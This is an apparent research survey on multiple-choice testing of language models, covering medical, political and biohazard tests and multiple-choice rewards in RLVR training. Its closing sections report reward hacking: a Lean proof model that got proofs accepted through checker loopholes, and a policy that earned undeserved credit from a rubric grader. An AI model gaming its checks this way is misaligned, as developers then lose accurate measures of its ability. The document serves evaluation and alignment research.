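Telling the model to use a fixed form, such as "Answer: C", nearly solves the problem of reading its answer, but it can lower the model's accuracy. On science and mathematics questions, models scored 2.5 points higher when they could write freely than when they had to use the fixed form. The difference was small in the humanities, probably because those questions depend more on recalling facts than on reasoning. Scores from one-letter answers may therefore underestimate a model's ability in the subjects where reasoning helps most.

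The text patterns tended to underestimate models because they missed choices written in an unexpected way. Molfese's team used 18 patterns, and some responses still matched none of them. Counting every unmatched response as wrong penalises a model for its phrasing.

Extracting models can make the opposite mistake and give credit for a response with no clear answer. One model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "Answer: B. Africa", although Europe was option A. The human readers were told to mark such contradictions as invalid. The team built a test of 1,000 responses whose final answer contradicted their reasoning, and the larger extracting model marked only 1.9% of them as invalid. On another 1,000 responses that argued for several options at once, it marked 10.9% as invalid.

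An extracting model may answer the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave such a model questions along with responses that didn't settle on any option, so it should have reported that there was no valid answer. On MMLU, it named an option anyway in 15% to 59% of cases, depending on how the response was worded, and that option was correct in 68% to 75% of those cases. Random guessing would have been correct only 25% of the time, so the extractor was probably using its own knowledge. A tester who relies on it could credit a model with answers that the model never gave.

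## Using multiple-choice scores to judge medical skill, values and dangerous knowledge

Misreading a model's answer letter does little harm if the score only places the model on a leaderboard. It matters more when someone uses the score to decide whether patients may consult the model, whether it will treat political questions fairly, or whether its developer can safely publish it. In each case, people will ask the model questions without giving it a list of answers.

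### Medical skill

One question in MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, describes a three-week-old boy whose left forefoot turns inward but straightens when someone tickles it. The options for what to do next are a brace, two operations and reassurance. Reassurance is correct because the problem usually goes away by itself. A doctor seeing this patient would have to think of reassurance without a list of options. The options also reveal much of the case. When Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) hid the question from GPT-5 mini in *ReMedQA*, the model guessed from the options that it was about foot deformities in babies and chose reassurance.

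The main experiment tested whether small changes to a question alter a model's answer. Each of 11 models answered 3,154 exam questions in seven versions: the standard version, an open-ended version, and five that made one change each. These five removed the option letters, used Roman numerals instead, moved the correct option to position D, asked for the three wrong options, or replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options". The table shows the results for five of the models, averaged over three sets of exam questions.

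| Model | Standard | Open-ended | Key replaced | All seven versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 90.6% | 85.8% | 64.1% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4% | 79.9% | 42.0% | 35.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.2% | 73.1% | 36.0% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.6% | 69.9% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 67.5% | 15.0% | 6.3% |

Much of the models' apparent unreliability in the last column comes from one version, in which "none of the above" replaces the correct answer. GPT-5 mini got 64.1% of the questions right in that version, so it couldn't have scored higher than that across all seven. This is also the most doubtful of the changes, because some models avoid "none of the above" even on questions they can otherwise answer correctly. Without that version, GPT-5 mini got all six other versions right on 72.4% of the questions, so it still made at least one mistake on more than a quarter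 of them.

The same version affects the paper's conclusion that medical training doesn't make models more reliable. When all seven versions are counted, two of the three medical models did worse than the general models they were built from. When the version with the replaced key is left out, all three did better (24.9% against 20.8% for MedGemma, for example). Cocchieri's team suggests that medical training may teach a model to assume that one of the options is always right.

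Some medical models are unreliable even when only the order of the options changes. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), shuffling the options changed 59.1% of a medical model's answers. The model chose A 45.9% of the time, although A was correct only 32.2% of the time.

### Two studies that disagree about small models

Hospitals often can't send patient data to an outside company, so they may want a small model that runs on their own computers. Multiple-choice scores could make such a model look better or worse than it is, and recent studies disagree about which.

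In Cocchieri's study, all six small models scored 5 to 12 points higher without options, while the five large ones scored 2 to 5 points lower. Removing the options cut GPT-5 mini's lead over MedGemma 4B from 26 points to 16. Multiple choice therefore seemed to understate the small models' ability. *From Small to Large* found that hiding the options instead widened the gap between its large and small models.

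Both studies tested MedGemma 4B on MedQA. Its score rose from 65.7% with answer options to 73.0% without them in Cocchieri's study, but fell from 85.5% to 43.1% in the other. Cocchieri's team dropped only 14 of the 1,273 MedQA questions as unsuitable for open answers, so the choice of questions can't explain much of the difference.

Grading probably explains more. In *From Small to Large*, a language model compared each free answer with only the answer key. In Cocchieri's study, the grading model saw all four options and chose the one the answer matched. Suppose a model says that the baby's foot needs no treatment but that a doctor should check it again in three months. A grader with the option list would match this to the option of reassurance, since the alternatives are a brace and surgery. A grader with only the key might reject it for adding a follow-up visit. The list can help a vague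 answer get marked correct even if the tested model never sees it.

Cocchieri's team also used a second model to accept valid answers that matched none of the options. These made up at most 10% of all answers, so they can't account for all of the 30-point difference between the two open-ended scores. The way free answers were graded also can't explain the 20-point difference between MedGemma's multiple-choice scores. The teams used different prompts and ran the model on different systems, and either difference may have affected the scores.

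A hospital could check which result applies to it by having a clinician grade a sample of open-ended answers from the models it is considering. Grading 200 answers at five minutes each would take about 17 hours. Running the models is cheap by comparison. The 12 models in *From Small to Large* answered 2,576 open-ended questions for $18.85 in total, and the grading model cost about $105, including its use in a second experiment.

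A partial fix takes even less work. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) removes combined options such as "answers C and D are correct" and asks models to mark every correct answer. A program can find the questions to change because exam questions follow regular patterns. The paper's changes, which include making some questions open-ended, cover 68% of more than 38,000 questions.

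People also score lower on medical questions without options, so part of the models' drop is normal. Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *It is Too Many Options*, gave medical questions in both formats to people and to three older models, including GPT-4o. Without options, the models lost 39 points on average and the people lost 22. All 12 models in *From Small to Large* exceeded the 60% pass mark on MedQA with options, but only seven did without them. That pass mark is for people who can see the options, so scoring below it without options doesn't mean the other five failed the exam.

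### From exam questions to patients

An exam question also summarizes the case, so someone has already picked out the relevant facts. Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, measured how much this helps. They turned neurosurgery board questions into conversations in which GPT-4o had to question a simulated patient, played by another copy of the model. In one version it could also request examination findings and test results. These are GPT-4o's scores on the 218 questions without images.

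| Source of information | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Written case summary | 89.0% | 78.4% |
| Conversation with the patient | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Conversation plus findings and test results | 67.4% | 61.8% |

GPT-4o scored 28 points lower when a conversation replaced the summary, even though it still had the answer options. Removing only the options lowered its score by less than half as much. The options raised its score by about 31 points when it could talk only to the patient, but by about 6 when it could also ask for results. A model that hasn't gathered enough information for a diagnosis can still pick the most likely of four options, so a multiple-choice score can hide that failure.

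Ten neurosurgery residents got 70.0% right in conversations without answer options, compared with 28.3% for GPT-4o. Each resident answered only eight questions, and GPT-4o's true score on such questions could plausibly be from 9% to 48%. Doctors sometimes do poorly in simulations too. In *AgentClinic*, which also uses simulated patients, three physicians averaged 54% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.1%.

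Simulations miss further problems that arise with real patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

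When given the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than people using their usual methods, and were no better than that group at choosing what to do. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer.

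An exam without answer options wouldn't have predicted how well people did with the models' help, because the models were already naming conditions without a list. The team also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to users' results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated users did better than real users, and their results were a poor predictor of real users' results.

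These models are old, and newer ones may reply to users with better questions. But testing that requires real users and takes far more work than an exam. Bean's team needed seven doctors to write and assess ten cases, and 600 responses from each of the four groups.

### Political and moral values

Companies and researchers also use questionnaires to judge whether a model might push its users toward a political position. In the popular Political Compass Test, respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree" for each of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The test has no neutral option, so it requires opinions that a model might never express to a user.

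Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to make the model choose an option. Röttger's team tested ten models, all from January 2024 or earlier, without that instruction. No model chose an option for more than 75.8% of the statements, and four never chose one.

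The team read 100 of the replies that the test can't score. The model gave arguments for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. These replies are better evidence of how a model will discuss politics with users than a forced choice is. A public service may want balanced replies, but the test can't record them.

Small changes to the wording of the instructions or questions affected how models answered the Political Compass Test. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the instructions made one version of GPT-3.5 choose an option more often, while the Llama 2 models largely stopped choosing. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Its position on the compass moved by more than the distance between Joe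 Biden's and Donald Trump's positions before the 2020 election.

However, the two models that the team tested with different wordings always landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass. The test may therefore be good enough to show a model's general direction, but not whether one model is slightly further left than another. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds. It concedes that four fixed options can't capture the detail of an open answer, but argues that they make large comparisons practical, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. It treats its results as positions on this test, not as a model's unconstrained political reasoning.

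Even the general direction of a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it writes without options. Röttger and colleagues found that answers changed again in a more realistic open-ended setting. They recommend testing models on requests that users of a particular product are likely to make, wording each request in several ways, and limiting the conclusions to that product.

This doesn't take much more work. Ten wordings of each of 62 requests would produce 620 replies per model, which would take about ten hours to read at a minute each. Judging the replies is harder. Two members of Röttger's team sorted the 100 replies by whether they argued for one side, argued for both, refused or did none of these, and they disagreed on 18.

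Questions about safe behaviour have a similar weakness. Suppose a test describes a user who asks for help reading a partner's private messages and offers four replies, one of them a polite refusal. A model that picks the refusal shows it can recognise the reply the examiner wants. It might still help if a real user asked for the same thing as one step in a long technical task.

The test can also make the opposite error, because a model may have learned to refuse such requests in conversation but have little practice at choosing between descriptions of replies. It could then pick a bad option even though it would have refused the actual request. The small Gemma model that judged medical urgency correctly in writing but kept choosing B had this kind of problem. A developer who wants to know what a model will do has to send it the request and read the reply.

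### Dangerous knowledge

A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has to decide beforehand whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A direct test would mean helping people to make one. Developers and researchers therefore use substitutes such as WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions, written by experts, about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The multiple-choice format has an extra advantage here because the model answers only with a letter. Free answers to questions about real threats might contain dangerous instructions, and someone would have to read and store them.

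In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP-Bio to test whether a model stays ignorant of this subject if its training text leaves it out. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text that a program had filtered to remove relevant documents. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio, or 33% after correction for chance. The filtered models had much less of this knowledge but did as well on general tests.

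Clues in the answer options can spoil this kind of comparison. Suppose they give away the correct answer on 30% of the questions. A filtered model that knows no relevant biology would get those right and guess correctly on a quarter of the rest, for a score of 47.5%. If the unfiltered model scored 50%, filtering would seem to have failed, even though the filtered model had learned nothing dangerous.

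O'Brien's team therefore made two versions of the test that are less open to shortcuts. One is a smaller set of multiple-choice questions. The other uses a cloze format with likelihood scoring, so a model can't compare the options. But likelihood scoring did very badly on hard mathematics problems, and it may also miss dangerous knowledge that a model could work out by reasoning.

Another way to measure the effect of test-taking skill is to ask about things that no model could have learned. For *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues wrote textbooks and multiple-choice questions about an imaginary organ called the Glianorex. A model that beats chance on these questions without reading the textbooks must be using clues or general reasoning. Similar questions about imaginary microbes could show how much of a WMDP-Bio score comes from test-taking skill.

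Even if a model scored highly without using shortcuts, the score wouldn't show that it could help someone carry out a dangerous project. Recognising a fact about a laboratory technique is much easier than guiding a beginner through it, noticing what went wrong and suggesting a fix. Bean's study shows how much of a model's ability can be lost when a person uses it, even when the model can answer correctly on its own. This is only limited reassurance, because a determined person can ask many times and may already know which details to include.

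A low score may not rule out danger either. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. The test also gives little information about how a model will behave after someone modifies it. Many safety methods train a finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge, and according to the paper, others can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of further training. A model that scores near chance when it is released could therefore score much higher a week later.

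Dangerous knowledge was harder to restore in the filtered models, which resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But none of the defences tested, including filtering combined with suppression, withstood further training followed by access to the relevant documents.

An error that lowers the score is more serious in a hazard test than in a medical exam, because it makes the model look safer than it is rather than less useful. This can happen when a model knows the answer but names the wrong letter. A tester should therefore check low scores by asking the same harmless questions in open form, and by testing the model again after further training and with documents supplied. This is practical for a developer, since the further training in O'Brien's test used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model.

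To find out whether a model gives people practical ability, researchers would have to compare people working with and without it on a harmless task that requires similar skills. This would resemble Bean's experiment, but a medical scenario takes minutes, while laboratory work can take weeks and requires equipment and supervision for each participant. A laboratory trial would therefore probably have far fewer participants, so it could miss a modest effect.

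## Using multiple-choice questions as a training reward

Unlike in the tests described so far, each answer in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model, so a lucky guess affects what the model learns as well as its score. Trainers still want multiple-choice questions because these can be written from almost any text, while automatic checks for free answers exist mainly in mathematics and programming. *BioAlchemy* (2026), for instance, uses a language model to write such questions from passages of biology papers and specifies the position of the correct answer in advance.

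### How a letter becomes a reward

During training, the model answers each question several times. In each attempt, it writes out its reasoning and then picks an option, and a program gives the attempt 1 point if that option matches the key and 0 otherwise. The four training studies below use versions of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each attempt's score with the average for all the attempts at the same question.

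Suppose a model answers a question eight times and chooses the correct option three times. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 3/8 = 0.375, so each successful attempt is 0.625 above average and each of the others is 0.375 below. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely, roughly in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

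Training adjusts the model's reasoning along with its choice of letter, although the program never checks the reasoning. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model had to choose from seven birth dates for the New Zealand actress in a picture. It rejected three dates in June and July as "too close to the New Year" and chose 5 July 1984, which was correct. In training, that answer would have earned a full point and made similar reasoning more likely.

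Blind guesses earn reward too. With four options and eight attempts, a model that guesses at random will pick the correct answer at least once on about 90% of questions (1 − 0.75⁸). In the open-ended version, all eight attempts would usually fail and the question would have no effect on training. Luck doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so it mostly adds noise that tends to cancel out over many questions. Shortcuts do more harm. If the longest option is correct more often than chance, picking it will keep earning more reward than other guesses, and training will strengthen the habit.

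### How often faulty reasoning earns a point

*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* calls a reward spurious if the model chose the key despite faulty reasoning. Let f be the share of attempts with faulty reasoning and n the number of options. Of these faulty attempts, a share λ end in a blind guess, which finds the key with probability 1/n. In the rest, the model prefers some options to others, and this preference leads it to the key with probability s. The share of all attempts that earn a spurious reward is therefore

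f × [(1 − λ)s + λ/n].

Suppose 60% of attempts contain faulty reasoning. Half of these end in a random guess among four options (λ = 0.5), and the rest choose the correct option 40% of the time (s = 0.4). A faulty attempt then earns a point with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5/4 = 0.325, so 0.6 × 0.325 = 19.5% of all attempts earn a point despite faulty reasoning. If the other 40% of attempts reason soundly and always choose the correct option, 59.5% of all attempts earn a point, and about a third of those points go to faulty reasoning.

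Training would still favour sound reasoning in this example, since a sound attempt scores 1 point and a faulty one averages 0.325. But if the model never reasons soundly about a question, training favours whichever shortcut most often leads to the correct option.

A trainer can reduce spurious rewards by adding options or making the distractors more tempting, which lowers s. The table keeps f at 0.6 and λ at 0.5.

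| Options | s | Attempts earning a spurious reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4, with weak distractors | 0.4 | 19.5% |
| 10, with weak distractors | 0.4 | 15.0% |
| 4, with strong distractors | 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 2, with a strong distractor | 0.1 | 18.0% |

With these invented numbers, better distractors help more than extra ones, and two options can produce slightly fewer spurious rewards than four. In practice, changing the options would probably also change f and λ.

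The paper also measured the spurious share, using DeepSeek-V3.1 to judge whether the reasoning behind each answer was sound and people to check its verdicts. The share fell from 24.1% to 9.5% when MMLU-Pro questions had ten options instead of two, and from 26.0% to 11.0% when questions from the medical exam set MedQA had better distractors. The samples contained only 400 and 200 pairs of responses, but these drops are too large to be due to chance.

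### Making the distractors more tempting

The same paper found that models do best when tested with as many options as they trained on. The evidence comes mainly from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, and questions from MMLU-Pro. After training on two options, Llama scored 80.3% on two-option questions and 52.4% on ten-option ones. After training on ten, it scored 77.0% and 58.6%. Models trained on two options did worse on ten-option questions partly because they still favoured A and B. Mixing questions with different numbers of options avoided most of the loss.

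To find the most tempting distractors, the researchers had a model answer each question eight times and counted how often it chose each wrong option. They then trained Llama and Qwen2 on two-option questions, each with the correct answer and one distractor, and tested them on questions with ten options. With the least tempting distractor, Llama scored 49.4% and Qwen2 39.9%. A random distractor gave 52.4% and 46.7%, and the most tempting one gave 53.2% and 47.0%. So the least tempting distractors hurt performance, but the most tempting ones were barely better than random ones. With the least tempting distractors, the models soon got many questions right on every attempt, which left nothing to learn from those questions, and they wrote less reasoning.

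The paper's own method, Iterative Distractor Curation, improves the options before training starts:

1. Drop any distractor that the model never chooses.
2. Have a language model write replacements, and keep those that the model being trained sometimes chooses.
3. Once the list is full, keep trying to replace the weakest distractor with a more tempting one.
4. After seven rounds, use the version of the full list on which the model did worst.

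This procedure is likely to select second correct answers, because a correct answer is chosen often and so looks like an excellent distractor. A language model therefore checks each candidate against the key. Over 5,000 questions, it caught 652 candidates that meant the same as the key, such as "thiamine" for vitamin B1. But its instructions are to reject only options identical in meaning to the key. A different answer that is also correct would pass the check, and the model being trained would lose points for choosing it.

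The researchers trained both models on MedQA in several ways and averaged their scores over five medical tests.

| Training | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original options | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Questions rewritten without options | 40.4% | 50.5% |
| Curated options | 42.6% | 51.9% |

Curation therefore added 1.7 points for Qwen2 and about 2.5 for Llama, compared with training on the original options. The gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points in the paper's summary are over the untrained models. Its repeated runs also show a gap of about 3.2 points between curated and original options, but the scores listed there for the original options almost exactly match the untrained models' scores in the main results, so the smaller figures are safer estimates of what curation added.

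Four of the five tests are multiple-choice, which put the models trained without options at a disadvantage. On the fifth, PubMedQA, the answer is yes, no or maybe. Curation raised Qwen2's score there from 72.5% to 74.0% and left Llama's almost unchanged (77.8% before, 77.6% after). The study is good evidence that better distractors make models better at medical multiple-choice tests, but it provides very little evidence about free answers.

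Curation may not always change a question much. In the paper's worked example, a question about a patient's heart murmur, the model got every attempt right with the original options. After several rounds of replacement, the three distractors had the same wording as before.

### Masked steps from proofs, code and textbooks

The best evidence that this kind of training can improve free answers comes from *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026). It used text that trainers usually leave out of RLVR because no program can check it: olympiad problems (including proofs) from a mathematics forum, programming problems without tests, and university textbook questions with long answers. GPT-5 removed several important steps from each solution and wrote distractors in a similar style, which produced more than 700,000 questions. The model being trained saw the solution with a gap and chose the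 missing steps from nine options.

One example comes from a programmer who wanted to create a five-by-five table of integers in C. The missing line reserves memory for the five integers in each row. One distractor reserves memory for only one integer, which is a bug. Another reserves memory for five pointers, which hold memory addresses. On ordinary computers a pointer takes at least as much memory as an integer, so a program with that line would waste some space but still work. A test that ran the program would accept it, but the multiple-choice reward treats it as wrong.

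The main experiment started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained with RLVR for 333 steps on an older set of problems. The researchers then continued training on either the old problems alone or the old problems plus the new questions.

| Tests | At 333 steps | More of the old problems | New questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (6 benchmarks) | 71.7% | 70.4% | 73.8% |
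| Programming (6) | 53.5% | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| Science (1) | 64.4% | 62.9% | 66.8% |
| Following instructions (1) | 76.1% | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Logic puzzles (1) | 80.1% | 81.1% | 81.3% |

Adding the new questions raised the average score across all 15 benchmarks by about 2.0 points, while continuing with only the old ones lowered it by about 0.4. The paper's headline figures, a gain of 2.27 and a loss of 0.79, are averages of the results for mathematics, programming and science. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after much longer training also improved, by 2.7 points in mathematics, 2.1 in programming and 3.5 in science.

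Most of these tests require the model to produce an answer or a program, so the models learned more than how to pick from a list. The science result is weaker evidence of this because it comes only from GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, though. The run with new questions lasted 270 further steps and the other only 156, although in a separate experiment the new questions also helped when both runs had 200 steps. More importantly, only one run had new material, and new open-ended problems might have helped just as much. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still produced a mixture of right and wrong attempts on only about 25% of the old problems, compared with about 70% of the new ones.

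Lu and colleagues considered asking the model to fill the gap in its own words, but a second model would have to grade every attempt during training, which takes a lot of computation. The open-ended format also gave the model almost nothing to learn from. On more than 83% of the mathematics questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed all 16 attempts, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from scratch. With three answer options, most questions were too easy because the model could look for flaws in the distractors. With nine options, over 70% of questions produced both right and wrong attempts.

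These are good practical reasons for using nine options with this model. They don't show that free answers are a worse way to learn, since the open-ended version failed mainly because the model didn't follow the instructions. A trainer could perhaps have fixed that with a few examples or a clearer task.

The same method produced about 180,000 questions from web pages about computer security. After 100 steps of training on these, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained an average of 4.4 points on three security benchmarks. Nearly four fifths of that gain came from one benchmark, CTI-MCQ, a multiple-choice test.

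### Choosing between two full responses

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two complete responses to the same request, because a story or a piece of advice has no missing step with one right answer. They took about 20,000 requests from existing collections, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and shuffled the order of the two. A model earned a point if it named the preferred one. The researchers left out questions that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time.

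Models trained on these questions alone only had to name A or B, and their responses became very short. The team fixed this by adding some ordinary training, in which the model wrote full responses and a reward model scored them. This training used only 5% of a set of prompts, and its reward had a weight of 0.1.

The mixed method beat training with the reward model alone. On seven open-ended benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.76 with the mixed method and 37.47 with the reward model alone, a gain of 3.29 points. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 2.30 points. A 14-billion-parameter model without a reasoning mode gained only 0.50 points, and the mixed method scored higher on four of the seven benchmarks.

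The gains behind the 3.29-point average varied widely between benchmarks. Nearly half of the average came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose by 10.6 points, while MT-Bench is scored out of 10 and so could hardly affect it. The two methods also used different prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave both methods prompts from the same set, the gain fell to 1.75 points.

The small amount of ordinary training seems to matter a lot. The team ran the mixed method twice on the 14-billion-parameter model with the same multiple-choice questions, changing only the prompts for the reward model. The average score was 35.60 with one set of prompts and 40.76 with the other. This gap of more than 5 points is larger than the mixed method's advantage in either comparison, so the multiple-choice questions can't account for all of the higher score.

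The questions seem to add something beyond the information about which response people preferred. The team also trained the model directly on the same pairs using direct preference optimization, a standard method that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. That model scored only 33.77, compared with 32.66 before training. Perhaps a model has to reason about what makes a response good in order to choose between two, and can then use that reasoning when it writes. Responses after mixed training were about as long as those after reward-model training, so the graders weren't simply rewarding length.

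### When practice with options harms free answers

Liu and colleagues found that multiple-choice training can make a model worse at answering questions without options. They used their ReVeL method to rewrite about 5,000 multiple-choice questions without options, then trained two Qwen2.5-VL models, which can read images, on either the original or the rewritten questions. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, each tested in both formats.

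| Training | 3B, with options | 3B, open-ended | 7B, with options | 7B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Multiple choice plus other open questions | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Rewritten questions | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Multiple-choice training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 4.1 points when questions came with answer options and lowered it by 3.8 points when they didn't. The gap between the two formats grew from about 15 points to 23. A developer who looked only at the multiple-choice score would have thought the model had improved.

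Training on the rewritten questions, which had no options, raised open-ended accuracy by 6.7 points for the smaller model and 5.5 for the larger one, compared with no training. It also raised multiple-choice scores almost as much as training on the original questions did. The gains from training on the original questions, however, didn't carry over to open-ended questions.

ReVeL rewrote both the training questions and the tests, so some of the open-ended gain may come from practice with the tests' answer format. The smaller model's biggest gain, 12.9 points, was on EMMA, where about half of the rewritten questions are lists of true-or-false statements. But both models also gained at least 4 points on each of the other three benchmarks, which contain fewer such lists.

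### Why the results differ

The four studies used different material, combined it with different rewards and tested different things.

| Study | Multiple-choice material | Other rewards in training | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* | Medical exam questions | None | Mostly multiple-choice |
| Lu and colleagues | Missing steps in solutions | Checked answers and programs | Mostly free answers and programs |
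| Zhang and colleagues | Pairs of full responses | Reward model | Open-ended requests |
| Liu and colleagues | Questions about images | None in the run that did worst | Both formats |

The other rewards probably explain much of the disagreement. In both studies where multiple-choice training helped with open-ended tasks, the models were also trained to write free answers. Liu's team saw the effect within a single study. When they added ordinary open-ended questions to the multiple-choice ones, the larger model's open-ended score rose from 24.7% to 29.5%, slightly above where it had started. Some of that gain may come from the extra training data, but the collapse in response length that Zhang's team observed also suggests that a model trained only to choose answers may lose some of its ability to write them.

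How much a model learns from multiple-choice training also depends on the material. To choose a missing step in a proof, a model has to follow the steps around it, which is useful practice for writing proofs. Choosing an actress's birth date from seven dates gives much less practice in recalling one. Weak distractors make the practice even less useful. Liu's team used the options that came with their data, while Lu's team used GPT-5 to write plausible distractors for each question.

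Lu's questions may still contain shortcuts, because forum users and textbook authors wrote most of the correct steps, while GPT-5 wrote all the distractors. The same kind of mismatch reveals the correct answers in HellaSwag. With RLVR, a model can learn such patterns over thousands of questions. The gains in mathematics and programming show that Lu's models also learned something else, but a choices-only test before and after training would show how much of the reward came from style.

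Model size doesn't explain the pattern well. In Liu's study, the larger model lost more open-ended accuracy than the smaller one, and the advantage of training and testing with the same number of options persisted in a 14-billion-parameter model. But all the models in these studies, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model may find sound reasoning more often and so depend less on shortcuts, or it may be better at finding shortcuts. The four studies can't show which effect is larger.

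A better test would train two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with answer options and one without, and include the same other tasks in both runs. It would then test both models on free-form answers in a format that neither had practised.

### Developers that remove the options

Some developers have avoided multiple-choice rewards. ByteDance reports in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) that it turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer or fill-in-the-blank questions so that its reasoning model couldn't guess. After cleaning, the company had 100,000 problems in mathematics and science. The developers of Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model, also discarded or converted multiple-choice questions, according to *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*. In finance, *FEVO* (2025) describes rewriting such questions to stop models from exploiting the reward. Its method can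 turn one question into several open ones by building a new question around each option. The final training set had 32,000 questions.

Without the options, training needs another way to check whether an answer is right. ByteDance first used answer matching, but its matcher sometimes gave different verdicts on equivalent answers such as 2¹⁹ and 524,288. A second version, which reasons before giving a verdict, was correct on 99.3% of 456 hard cases, compared with 82.7% for the first. ByteDance chose those cases because the first version handled them inconsistently, so 82.7% understates that version's general accuracy. ByteDance also reports that the second version is harder to exploit, but its reasoning uses a lot of computing power.

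Grading by matching the final answer still leaves some spurious rewards. A model can guess a number and check that it fits, or reach the right result by a faulty argument, as many did on the inequality problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that RLVR encourages this, because guessing and checking sometimes earns a point while giving up never does, but it doesn't test the conjecture by training a model. Removing the options does make lucky guesses much rarer when there are many possible answers.

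Even formal proof checkers can have loopholes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that during the training of a model that writes proofs in Lean, the share of accepted proofs jumped around step 80. The model had found ways to get proofs accepted without proving the intended theorem, and the developers had to fix the checking program before resuming training.

### Graders that reward the wrong thing

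For long answers, the main alternative to multiple choice is a rubric. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of released models, describes training in which a language model checked each response against a list of criteria. The reward was the share of criteria the response met. This method rewards a model for writing the whole answer, but the model can also learn to write responses that the grader marks as meeting criteria when they don't.

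In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, they asked three leading models to check the criteria that the grader had just begun to accept, and counted a point as undeserved if all three rejected it.

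With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the share of newly accepted criteria that didn't deserve acceptance rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. These rates aren't comparable with the spurious rates for multiple choice because they cover only newly accepted criteria, but they show that a grader's mistakes can become more common as a model trains against it. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o mini improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

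Both graders made similar mistakes. They gave full credit to responses that met only part of a criterion, assumed that responses had made points they never stated, or accepted related ideas as the right ones. A checking program can't make these mistakes because it only compares letters, so a persuasive explanation can't get the model credit for a wrong choice.

Even when the model was trained with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers covered more of the required points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubric omitted some of these qualities, so the model could earn more points while its answers got worse overall.

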